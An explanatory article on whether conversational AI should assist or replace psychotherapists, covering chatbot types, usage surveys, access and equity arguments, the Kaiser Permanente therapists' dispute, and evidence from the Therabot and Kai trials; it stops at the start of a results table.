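# AI in mental health care: a tool for clinicians or a substitute for them?

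## What does it mean for AI to assist a therapist rather than replace one?

Conversational AI is software that converses with people in ordinary written or spoken language. In auxiliary use, it supports mental health care for which a human clinician remains responsible, for instance by drafting session notes or coaching a patient through homework. In substitution, it does what a clinician would otherwise do, and no clinician is responsible for the patient. Clinicians, developers and lawmakers disagree about whether to confine AI to auxiliary use, partly because software can take over some parts of a therapist's job without the others.

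### What a psychotherapist does

Psychotherapy treats mental distress mainly through conversation. Depending on the country, the therapist may be a psychologist, a psychiatrist, a social worker or a counsellor. The therapist first assesses the person by asking about symptoms, medical history, alcohol and drug use, family and work, and often adds a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, which uses nine questions to score depression from 0 to 27. The therapist then uses this information to develop a formulation, an account of what keeps this person's problem going, which guides the choice of treatment.

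Throughout treatment, the therapist watches for signs of suicide risk, violence, or child abuse. Handling these risks can mean writing a safety plan with the patient, calling a crisis team, or breaking confidentiality to protect someone. The therapist is accountable for all of this work. A licensed professional keeps a record, owes the patient a duty of care, and can lose their licence or be sued for malpractice.

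Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is the therapy that appears most often in work on AI, largely because it is so structured. It uses exercises to change unhelpful thoughts and behaviours. A depressed patient who thinks "I fail at everything" might write the thought down, list the evidence for and against it, and look for a fairer version. She might also schedule activities she has been avoiding. The therapist usually asks questions until the patient reaches the fairer thought herself, a method called Socratic questioning. All of this depends to some degree on the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment.

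### From ELIZA to large language models

The idea of giving some of this work to a computer dates to the 1960s. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped "my" for "your", and put the pieces into a stock template. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist of Carl Rogers's school, who often repeats a patient's words as a question. Weizenbaum picked that style because it let the program keep a conversation going without any stored knowledge of the world.

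The same year, Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, and two colleagues proposed that a similar program could treat patients in hospitals short of therapists. They estimated that one time-shared computer could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum, who had built ELIZA to study language, came to reject the proposal on moral grounds. But Colby and his colleagues had written that the program would not replace human therapists, only free them from seeing one patient at a time. People who build supervised chatbots now make much the same argument.

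For decades, ELIZA's successors were also scripted, meaning that people wrote the content in advance and rules or a decision tree selected what the user saw next. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, put two well-known chatbots in this class, Woebot for depression and Tessa for eating disorders. Scripted chatbots handle unexpected replies badly. *A Beginner's Guide to Applying Large Language Models in Behavioral Interventions* gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm exhausted, so I didn't go for a walk today." A rule-based system may detect "didn't go", record a failure to follow the programme, and miss the exhaustion that explains it.

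A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is instead trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. It writes each reply anew from the conversation so far, so it can respond to the exhaustion. But clinicians have less control over what it says, because none of them has read the reply before the patient does.

### Three kinds of chatbot, and how many people use them

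Therapy chatbots such as Woebot, Wysa and Therabot are built to deliver psychological treatment or support. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini help with a wide range of tasks, and many people also talk to them about their troubles. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.ai, are designed to maintain a social or emotional relationship with the user.

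In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) set three minimum conditions for calling an LLM chatbot purpose-built: developers adapt the underlying model to mental health problems, add and test safeguards specific to mental health before release, and train the model with rewards tied to health outcomes and clinical appropriateness, not to user satisfaction alone. Most of these researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, so they have an interest in how the term is defined. The distinction is still useful, because a good trial of one purpose-built product is weak evidence about a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a more critical purpose, arguing that findings from bounded, purpose-built systems do not extend to general-purpose models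 that have had no clinical validation.

General-purpose chatbots have far more users, but estimates of how many people use them for mental health depend on how the survey question is worded. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 44% used ChatGPT and one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). A few days later, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked 1,343 US adults about the past year and found that 16% had used chatbots for "mental health information or advice", rising to 28% of those aged 18 to 29. Looking up the symptoms of panic disorder would count under KFF's wording but probably not under Pew's.

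Higher figures in the press are often shares of a smaller group. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. Only about half of US adults use chatbots, so Pew's one in ten comes to roughly a fifth of chatbot users. Broader wording might account for the gap between a fifth and a third. According to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults had at some point asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told nobody.

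In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025. Of those who used LLMs at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support. This figure calls for some caution because the online panel evidently leans towards keen users. In the panel, 92.7% had tried an LLM, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite.

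Users of companion chatbots are the hardest to count. Enock and Margetts found that 20.2% of their sample had tried one, but nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice, and about 1.5% of the sample used one daily. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship, while *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites another national survey in which 16% had done so. The same paper cites the company behind Replika as reporting more than 40 million users in 2025, but that figure gives little indication of how many people currently use it.

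Purpose-built chatbots hardly appear in these surveys. The brands in Pew's results, for instance, are general-purpose chatbots and Character.ai. Ash, a purpose-built chatbot, has a real user base, but it is tiny compared with ChatGPT's. One study gives a rough idea of its size. When Stamatis and colleagues wanted to question Ash's British users after the app left the UK market in January 2026, they could draw on 7,415 people who had used it in its last 90 days there.

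### What exactly gets replaced

"Replacing therapists" can mean three different things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Software that replaces a person at a task still assists the clinician if the clinician checks the result and takes responsibility for it. For example, a program can listen to a session and draft the note, or a chatbot on a clinic's website can collect symptoms and questionnaire scores before anyone sees the patient. The chatbot's task is close to triage, which means judging how urgent a need is and what level of care it calls for. If the clinic assigns appointments by the chatbot's score alone, the chatbot is a substitute for a clinician, even if the task looks small.

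Software can also replace an individual patient's therapist without anyone planning it. Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, note that the commercial therapy chatbots of the time were not intended to replace practitioners, but that some people used them that way. In KFF's poll, 42% of those who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a mental health professional. The rest did not all replace a therapist with AI, since some needed no treatment and others could not have got it.

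Some patients use a chatbot without their therapist's knowledge, which falls between assisting the therapist and replacing her. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed members of the public who already used chatbots for such support. Of the 111 who were in psychological treatment, 64% had not told their therapist about it. The chatbot is in some sense an addition to these patients' care, but a therapist cannot supervise conversations that she does not know about, so a patient's having a therapist is not enough to mean that the AI is assisting the therapist.

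Finally, an employer can use AI to replace staff even if every patient keeps a human therapist. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found concerns about health workers' jobs in 16 of the 101 articles they reviewed, and some writers feared that round-the-clock chatbots would be used as a reason to cut existing services. Suppose four therapists see 30 patients each, and using AI to write notes saves enough time for each to see 40. Three therapists can then see all 120 patients, and the employer can cut the fourth post, although every patient still has a responsible clinician and every case still counts as auxiliary use.

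### From assistance to autonomy

Stade and colleagues place AI's possible roles in therapy on a scale borrowed from self-driving cars. They illustrate it with CBT for insomnia, a short and highly standardised treatment.

| Stage | Equivalent in a car | AI's part in treating insomnia | Cost or risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | Emergency braking, lane-departure warning | Collects the patient's sleep diary in a chat before the session | Supervising the tool takes up the therapist's time |
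| Collaborative | Adaptive cruise control, with the driver watching | Summarises the diary and drafts a sleep schedule, which the therapist reviews and tailors | Busy therapists may fail to check the drafts |
| Fully autonomous | Self-driving car | Delivers the whole course over many sessions | The AI may miss a risk of suicide or give harmful care |

They expected software to be able to deliver concrete, standardised treatments sooner than it could treat a patient with several disorders, a drinking problem and legal problems. They judged assistive and collaborative systems more suitable for the short and medium term, and left open whether full autonomy should be a goal at all.

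The collaborative stage, in the middle of the scale, covers a wide range of arrangements. At one end, a therapist edits each AI-written message before it goes out. At the other, a chatbot runs a structured treatment while a clinician monitors the conversation and steps in when needed. Both have a human in the loop, meaning a qualified person who reviews AI output and remains responsible for clinical decisions.

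That phrase has since been used more loosely. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* (Kabrel, Stade and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 2024 paper, requires only that a clinician or care coordinator stays responsible for the patient, that people can review and act on what the AI produces, and that the AI makes no clinically consequential decision alone. Nobody has to watch in real time, so a therapist who reviews the AI's work afterwards, by reading a summary before each session, meets this standard. Kabrel and colleagues also accept some unsupervised tools, such as Rejoyn, a fixed-protocol app that US regulators have cleared for symptoms of depression. A clinician prescribes it, and the patient then uses it largely unmonitored. They want closer human involvement for open-ended, generative chatbots.

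In *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, Roca, Zangri and colleagues (2026) divide AI tools into two categories rather than placing them on a scale. "Substitutive AI" automates the therapeutic process, so the user deals with a chatbot or app without a psychologist's active involvement. "AI copilots" fit into the psychologist's routine, where they gather questionnaires and records, estimate risk, suggest treatments and draft reports. The paper compares copilots to a GPS, which proposes a route while the driver steers. A copilot may predict that a patient is likely to drop out, but the psychologist decides what to do about it.

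The paper's example is Psypilot, a platform that presents its output as drafts for a clinician to verify. Roca and colleagues concede that the assembled platform still needs independent evaluation, so it illustrates the idea but does not show that it works. The distinction between assisting and replacing a therapist also fits intermediate cases poorly. If a chatbot conducts the treatment while a psychologist skims its summaries, a clinician is involved, but whether her involvement counts as "active" depends on how much she reads and whether she can change anything.

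### Simulating a therapist, simulating a patient

An LLM can produce text that sounds like a therapist, but Stade and colleagues warn that this is not the same as treating someone. A model can write a good CBT-style alternative to a gloomy belief. But in 2024, when GPT-4 was current, they considered it unproven that a model could carry on the Socratic questioning that leads a patient to change her mind. Evaluating a model as a treatment requires finding out whether the patient got better, since a transcript only shows how well the model simulates a therapist.

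The same models can also play the patient. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists training as a separate application from therapy. A student practises interviewing or crisis management with a model that simulates a given set of symptoms and way of talking. For this purpose, the model mostly needs to resemble a real patient. An unrealistic simulation may teach bad habits that the student carries into real sessions, but nobody in the conversation is ill, and a student who handles a simulated suicidal patient badly can start again. Trials are needed to test whether such practice makes better therapists.

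### One patient, four arrangements

Suppose a woman with moderate depression, scoring 14 on the PHQ-9, is in weekly CBT. On Wednesday night of the fifth week, she begins to think that her family would be better off without her.

Suppose first that AI only writes the notes, and a patient has a suicidal thought on Wednesday. Nobody responds that day unless she rings someone. On Monday she tells her therapist, who asks about plans and means and agrees a safety plan with her. The software then drafts the record. The therapist is responsible for both the treatment and the record, so if the draft leaves out the suicidal thought and the therapist signs it anyway, the mistake is the therapist's, as it would be if a careless human typist had left it out.

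A therapist might also assign AI exercises between sessions, such as a thought diary into which the patient types her thought. In a CBT exercise this is an ordinary entry, a negative belief to weigh against the evidence, but it is also a warning sign. Kabrel and colleagues would require any such system to recognise acute risk, show crisis resources at once and alert a designated clinical contact, though they add that nobody has yet developed comprehensive, validated protocols for doing so. The therapist chose the exercise and remains responsible for the treatment, including knowing who receives alerts outside working hours. The maker is responsible for whether the alert works as described.

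In another clinic a chatbot conducts the sessions, and a clinician reviews its summaries each Monday. Roca and colleagues find agreement across legal and regulatory analyses that clinicians remain responsible for clinical decisions even when AI does a substantial part of the work. But this clinician depends on the summary. If it reads "low mood, completed exercise" and leaves out a sign of danger, she is responsible for something she could have seen only by reading the whole transcript. Kabrel and colleagues' rule against consequential decisions by AI alone is also hard to follow here, because when a patient may be at risk on Wednesday night, the software has to decide whether to continue the exercise or raise the alarm. Roca and colleagues ask what counts as reasonable reliance on an algorithm but do not answer the question.

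In the last case, the patient has only the chatbot. It may detect the danger and give her the number of a crisis line, and a purpose-built chatbot should have been tested for this. But no clinician is responsible for her. Roca and colleagues say it is unclear whether the developer, the provider or the user is responsible when something goes wrong, and Stade and colleagues list liability among the issues the field has yet to settle. A court might eventually hold the company liable for a defective product, but that is different from having a duty to this patient that night. In practice, she has to judge for herself how urgent her case is, and if she stops typing, nobody is expecting her at an appointment on Monday.

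## Is AI care better than no care?

Supporters of autonomous AI care defend leaving patients with a chatbot and no responsible clinician by arguing that many of these patients never had a clinician. If the alternative is no help at all, they say, the chatbot doesn't have to match a good therapist to leave the patient better off.

### The case from access

There are far too few clinicians. In an interview with Webb (2026), *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances cited a World Health Organization estimate that a billion people need help and one million clinicians are available to provide it, or one for every thousand people in need. Frances chaired the task force behind DSM-IV, an earlier edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual. Rich countries are short of clinicians too. *Artificial intelligence conversational agents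 in mental health* (Lee, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 165 million Americans live in areas without enough mental health professionals, and that available psychiatrists meet only 27.2% of the need. *Engagement-Optimized Care* cites a 2022 survey in which 60% of US therapists were taking no new patients.

People who do find a service often have to wait for it. The same paper puts the average US wait at 48 days in 2025, and Kabrel and colleagues report a wait of four to five months for psychotherapy in Germany. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports that in England, the median time from referral to a second contact with community mental health services was 45 days in the last quarter of 2023, but one patient in ten waited 251 days or more. Patients on waiting lists generally get worse, according to Kabrel and colleagues.

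Cost keeps others from getting care. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* could not afford $200 for therapy or an online service's reduced rate. A chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. Among people who had used AI for physical or mental health, 19% told KFF that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason. The figure was 32% among those with household incomes under $40,000.

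Chatbots are also available at any hour. In KFF's poll, 65% of users said a major reason for using them was wanting quick or immediate help, far more than cited cost. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 63% of the Belgian students who used chatbots this way chose them for their constant availability.

Finally, some people would rather confide in a machine than in a person. Of those Belgian students, 46.6% found it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a real person. PBS reported that in a Gallup poll on AI and health, roughly two in ten users had been too embarrassed to talk to a person. Frances also thinks many people confide more easily in a machine, but he warns that these conversations are less private than they seem. Companies may store and share them, and a court can subpoena them, whereas the law protects much of what a patient tells a therapist.

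None of this yet shows that AI should work alone. Frances wants chatbots to serve as therapists' assistants. In *AI-Guided Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety*, Stojanovic, Stankovic and Ristic (2026) start from the same shortage and conclude that AI should complement clinicians. But supervision also takes time. If each clinician in Frances's estimate supervised a thousand people for ten minutes a week each, the work would take about 167 of the week's 168 hours. The best argument for autonomous care is that requiring a responsible clinician for every patient would leave most of the world's patients with neither a clinician nor a chatbot.

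### Who is the best available human?

Kabrel and colleagues quote a tech industry saying that AI is "often better than the best available human", and point out that at many stages of care the best available human is "nobody". They use the saying to argue for AI while patients are on waiting lists and between sessions, within care that a clinician manages. A company selling autonomous therapy could use the same saying to argue for care without a clinician.

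The care available differs between users and changes over time. A woman seven weeks from her first appointment has no therapist today but will have one soon. She benefits if a chatbot helps her cope until then, but she may miss out on treatment if it makes her feel just well enough to give up her place.

Many people who use AI for mental health also have other support. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. They recruited from a commercial online panel, so the results do not represent the country. Of the 638 who used AI for mental health at least once a week, 80% had seen a mental health professional at some point and 27% were seeing one at the time. Past treatment doesn't prove present access, since people lose insurance or move away. But respondents with no close friend to confide in were no more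 likely than others to use AI, which suggests that chatbots don't mainly serve people who have nobody to turn to. Across the whole sample, about 60% named family among their usual sources of support, and 58% named friends.

### When the gains cancel out

An invented example shows how much depends on the alternative. Suppose that users who would otherwise have had no help improve by 0.3 standard deviations, a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely people's scores vary. Suppose that users who would otherwise have seen a therapist end up 0.4 worse off than they would have been. If *d* is the share of users diverted from a therapist, the average effect is

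0.3 × (1 − *d*) − 0.4 × *d*

which is zero when *d* = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%. Below that share the chatbot helps on average, and above it the chatbot does harm.

The break-even share, above which diverted users make the average effect negative, depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 20% if people with no alternative gain only 0.1, and rises to 75% if the chatbot is nearly as good as a therapist, so that diverted users lose only 0.1. A third group of users keep their therapist and use the chatbot as well. If they make up half of all users and the chatbot makes no difference to them, the original break-even point falls to about 21% of all users.

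Even when the average effect is zero, 57 people in a hundred are better off and 43 are worse off. Someone who prioritizes people with no care might accept that trade-off.

The calculation also leaves out rare, severe harms, because they barely change an average. Suppose a chatbot contributes to one death per 100,000 users. Even if that death counted as a loss of 100 standard deviations, the average would fall by only 0.001 standard deviations. Frances thinks some people, including those with severe mental illness, dementia or chronic social isolation, should not use chatbot therapists until the products are much safer. This is a problem for the access argument, because chronically isolated people are among the most likely to have nobody else.

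### Do chatbots replace human care or add to it?

The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial in Mexico. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, studied 1,964 women with mild to severe psychological distress and gave some of them access to an AI-powered mental health app. Over six months, the women with access improved by 0.3 standard deviations and became more likely to seek traditional care. Because access was random, the increase is unlikely to reflect differences between women who choose to download such an app and those who don't. However, the trial tested only one app in one country, and an app may direct people to therapists in a way that ChatGPT does not.

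Results from surveys of ordinary use are more mixed. Ueda and colleagues asked AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether they now saw one more often, less often, or about as often as before they started using AI for mental health.

| AI users who had ever seen a professional | Number | Less often | Same | More often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
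| Currently seeing one | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

People in treatment more often reported an increase than a decrease in how often they saw therapists. The declines were concentrated among former patients, some of whom had presumably finished treatment or could no longer pay for it. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* stopped therapy "because of cost and everything" and used a chatbot to think things through instead. In a survey like this one, she might appear to have left therapy because of AI. The results for heavy users are more worrying, but there were only 83 of them, and the survey can't show whether heavy use led people to see therapists less or seeing therapists less led to heavy use.

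Comparing the 28.4% with the 43% in the example does not show that chatbots do more good than harm. "Less often" can mean one missed session or the end of treatment. "Same" includes both people who still see a therapist every week and people who saw nobody before and still see nobody. Only the second group belongs with the users who had no alternative. The question also left out the 127 AI users who had never seen a professional, some of whom might have seen one if chatbots did not exist.

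Other surveys also suggest that most users add AI to human care, while a minority use it instead. Gallup found that 14% of recent users of AI for health had skipped a visit to a provider because of what the AI told them, though that figure covers all health care, not just mental health. More than half used AI alongside traditional care, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 27.7% of young Americans who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health used chatbots for it, compared with 19.2% of the whole sample.

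Delays in seeking professional care are harder to detect. KFF asked whether people had followed up with a professional after using AI, but someone who waited a year would count the same as someone who called the next morning.

Kabrel and colleagues also raise the worry that clinically approved tools could make it seem normal to use any chatbot for therapy, and so draw more people away from human care. They reply that use of general-purpose chatbots is growing anyway, and that patients will choose a supervised alternative only if it is about as easy to use as ChatGPT.

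### Two tiers of care

Another objection is that the rich will keep their therapists while everyone else gets software. There is some evidence for this. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults, as had 21% of Black adults, 19% of Hispanic adults and 12% of White adults. These groups overlap, since younger and Hispanic adults are more often uninsured. After Ueda and colleagues adjusted for age, income and several other factors, the odds of using AI were still about twice as high for Black respondents as for White ones. But they found no clear pattern by income, which weakens the case for a simple split between rich and poor.

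*Engagement-Optimized Care* calls the arrangement a "structurally unfair tradeoff". People accept the risks because they have no other support, while the companies design their products to keep them talking and owe them no duty of care.

Taking the chatbot away today would not give any uninsured person a therapist. But governments and insurers decide how many therapists to pay for, and a cheap substitute gives them a reason to pay for fewer. Stojanovic and colleagues hope instead that AI will handle milder cases and relieve pressure on specialist services. The savings could then pay for more human care for the sickest patients, but only if whoever controls the budget chooses to spend them that way. Kabrel and colleagues see a similar problem even in supervised care. If nobody funds the staff who review the AI's output, the bottleneck moves from therapists to overworked care coordinators.

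### Kaiser Permanente and its therapists

About 2,400 therapists, social workers and psychologists in Northern California went on strike for a day on 18 March 2026 against Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit that both insures patients and provides their care. Their union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, accused Kaiser of deploying technology to replace their work. In a message to staff, Kaiser Permanente (2026) called the claim that it intended to replace clinicians with AI "categorically untrue". It said it had increased its licensed mental health clinicians in the region by 25% in five years and had never laid any off there. Newsday reported that Kaiser was not using AI for therapy, but that the union feared it would be tempted to do so once the technology was good enough.

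The more concrete complaints concern triage. In *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients*, Romeo (2026) interviewed a triage clinician at Kaiser's Walnut Creek centre whose team had shrunk from nine people to three in just over three years, as some of the work moved to automated tools. CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) reports that in July the union complained to the state regulator that an algorithm was screening patients and recommending care without clinician oversight. Kaiser responded, in KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, that it does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, that its online visit is only one route to care, and that every screen shows a number to reach a live person.

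Both sides could be right about staffing, since an employer can hire more therapists overall while cutting triage posts at one clinic. An "algorithm" may be a questionnaire with fixed scoring rules, so the complaint isn't evidence that conversational AI replaced any workers.

In the contract dispute, the union said Kaiser Permanente resisted wording that ruled out replacing therapists with AI and wanted to make layoffs easier. In June 2026, Kaiser said the union had rejected its proposal for a joint committee that would give "input and recommendations" on AI. Kaiser's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) repeated the offer before mediation in August and compared it to an agreement with another group of unions. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* describes that agreement as a landmark in giving workers a say in decisions about AI. Gokhale's *San Francisco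 supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI* (2026) reports that in September the city's Board of Supervisors sided with the therapists and urged Kaiser to limit AI in mental health care.

Kaiser's reluctance doesn't prove that it plans to replace anyone, since employers often avoid binding commitments. But a committee that can only make recommendations protects therapists much less than a clause they can enforce.

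The access argument is also weaker here than it is for someone with no insurance. Kaiser's members have paid for care, and California law requires health plans to provide it on time. According to KQED, settlements following state and federal investigations into access to care at Kaiser have cost it over $231 million since 2023. Kaiser says it has spent over $2 billion expanding mental health care since 2020 and now consistently meets the state's standards. If a member still can't get an appointment, that is partly because of how many clinicians Kaiser employs, so Kaiser can hardly justify giving her a chatbot by treating the shortage as outside its control.

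### What patients say they want

Most people prefer a human when researchers ask them directly. Ueda and colleagues had respondents rate help from a professional and help from AI on pairs of words such as "useless" and "useful". On a seven-point scale, professionals scored 1.7 points higher for a general mental health concern and 2.0 points higher for suicidal thoughts, both very large differences. The exception was heavy AI users, who rated the two about equally for a general concern, though only 56 of them answered that version of the question. They rated AI higher than other respondents did, but did not rate professionals lower.

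Lee and colleagues interviewed 29 adults with anxiety between December 2022 and February 2023, excluding anyone with a history of psychosis or attempted suicide. Most welcomed AI's potential to widen access, but they also wanted some human involvement and worried that people would come to see chatbots as a replacement for therapy. Some wanted AI used only for administrative work. The interviews began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when most participants knew chatbots from customer service, so their opinions of what chatbots can do are out of date. They may still want human contact.

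In KFF's poll, 85% of people who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but only 27% were very satisfied.

These findings are compatible with the access argument, because a person can prefer a therapist and still choose a chatbot when the therapist costs $200 and has no appointments for seven weeks. But they are a reason not to treat heavy chatbot use as proof that people want chatbots in place of therapists. *Engagement-Optimized Care* quotes a regular user whose main outlet was a chatbot: "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through."

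## How well do therapy chatbots work without a clinician?

The argument that chatbots widen access to care only requires them to help people more than no care would, and researchers have tested this many times. They have hardly tested whether a chatbot could replace a therapist, which would require it to help about as much as the therapist does and to be safe without supervision.

### The Therabot trial

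In March 2025, Dartmouth announced the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot (*First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 2025). Therabot is a large language model that a Dartmouth team trained further on mental health conversations curated by experts. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 US adults through Meta advertisements (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). Everyone had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or was at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems.

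The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot for four weeks, with a daily prompt. The other 104 were a waitlist control, a comparison group that gets the treatment only after the trial ends. The prompts then stopped, but users could keep talking to Therabot for another four weeks. Only seven of the 210 people dropped out.

After four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the National Elf Service's commentary on the trial. By week eight, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Clinicians usually count a drop of five points as meaningful.

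Dartmouth's publicity piece *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) instead reports average reductions among Therabot users of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. People on the waiting list also improved. Their improvement in depression was 43% as large as the users' at four weeks and 53% as large at eight, so around half of the users' improvement in depression might have happened without Therabot.

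Researchers usually report the difference between two groups as an effect size, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Campbell's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* lists effects of 0.85 and 0.90 for depression at two time points, about 0.8 for anxiety, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for weight concerns. The estimates for anxiety and weight concerns are imprecise. For weight concerns at four weeks, the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from 0.26 to 1.37.

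The depression figure also depends on the method of calculation. Dividing the 3.5-point gap at four weeks by the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores, about 6.1 points, gives 0.58, a moderate effect that would still be worth having. The published figure of 0.85, a large effect, must therefore come from a different way of standardising.

Users sent Therabot 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with it. They rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist, though a high rating may not mean the same thing when the therapist is software.

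The trial had other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. About 27% were already receiving other treatment, so some used Therabot in addition to human care. Around 60% had at least a bachelor's degree.

### Staff stepped in 28 times

Trained staff supervised Therabot, checking its replies after it had sent them and contacting the participant if something was wrong. The National Elf Service reports that they stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response.

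That is roughly one intervention per thousand messages that users sent, or about one for every four users, although some users may have needed more than one. At the same rate, 100,000 similar users would need about 26,000 interventions in eight weeks, including about 14,000 for safety concerns.

So few contacts are unlikely to explain an average gap of 3.5 points across the whole group, so Therabot itself probably produced most of the benefit. But nobody knows what would have happened to the people involved if the staff had not been there. The trial is therefore fair evidence that the same chatbot would relieve symptoms without staff, but not that it would be safe. A second AI system could check the replies instead of staff, but someone would first have to measure how many dangerous exchanges it misses.

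The developers largely agree. Campbell quotes Heinz, a psychiatrist, as saying when the results came out that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". In 2026 Dartmouth repeated the researchers' warning that such platforms can endanger users in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

### Why beating a waiting list is not enough

A trial that compares a chatbot only with a waiting list can't show how the chatbot compares with a therapist. Suppose three groups of depressed patients all start at an average of 15 on the PHQ-9. After eight weeks, the average is 12 for patients on the waiting list, 9 for those using the chatbot and 6 for those seeing a therapist. The chatbot beats the waiting list by three points, which is a moderate effect if the standard deviation is six, but only half the therapist's advantage over the waiting list. Without the therapy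 group, the trial would show the same three-point difference whether therapy brought patients down to 6, 9 or 12.

An effect size depends on the comparison group as much as on the treatment. Campbell compares Therabot's effects with older estimates of 0.85 for psychotherapy and 0.31 for antidepressants, and concludes that Therabot exceeds the drugs and approaches or matches the therapy. But antidepressant trials usually compare the drug with a placebo pill, and patients who take placebos improve partly because they expect to. People on a waiting list know that they are getting nothing yet. A chatbot compared with a waiting list can therefore show a larger effect than an equally effective drug compared with a placebo.

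Testing whether a chatbot is about as good as a therapist requires a non-inferiority trial. Researchers decide how much worse the chatbot could be and still be acceptable. They then randomly assign patients to one or the other and check whether the data rule out a larger shortfall.

Suppose the non-inferiority margin is two points on the PHQ-9 and therapists' patients improve by half a point more than the chatbot's users. With 50 people in each group and a standard deviation of six, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.9 points in the chatbot's favour to 2.9 in the therapist's. The therapist could still be almost three points better, so the trial has not shown non-inferiority, though a press release might call the two "equally effective" because the difference is not statistically significant. With 300 people in each group,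 the interval narrows to between 0.5 points in the chatbot's favour and 1.5 in the therapist's. The therapist's possible advantage is then smaller than the two-point margin, so the trial has shown that the chatbot is non-inferior.

A non-inferiority result means little if the margin is too wide. In the first example, therapy beat the waiting list by six points, so with a margin of six, the waiting list would count as non-inferior to a therapist. The therapy also has to work in the trial, because a chatbot that matches a badly delivered treatment may be no better than nothing. The simplest way to check is to include a third group that gets no treatment.

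### Kai against group therapy

The nearest thing to such a trial took place in Israel in 2025 with Kai, a chatbot that people use through WhatsApp or iMessage. Kai combines free conversation with structured exercises from CBT and other therapies. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 977 distressed university students to 12 weeks of Kai, 12 weekly 90-minute sessions of group therapy or a waiting list (*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, 2026). A clinical psychologist led each therapy group of about 20 students. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, also by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports nearly identical results for 995 students. Both papers appear to describe the same trial, so they count as one piece of evidence.

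| Group | Anxiety at start | Anxiety at 12 weeks | Anxiety 3 months later | Depression at start | Depression at 12 weeks | Depression 3 months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
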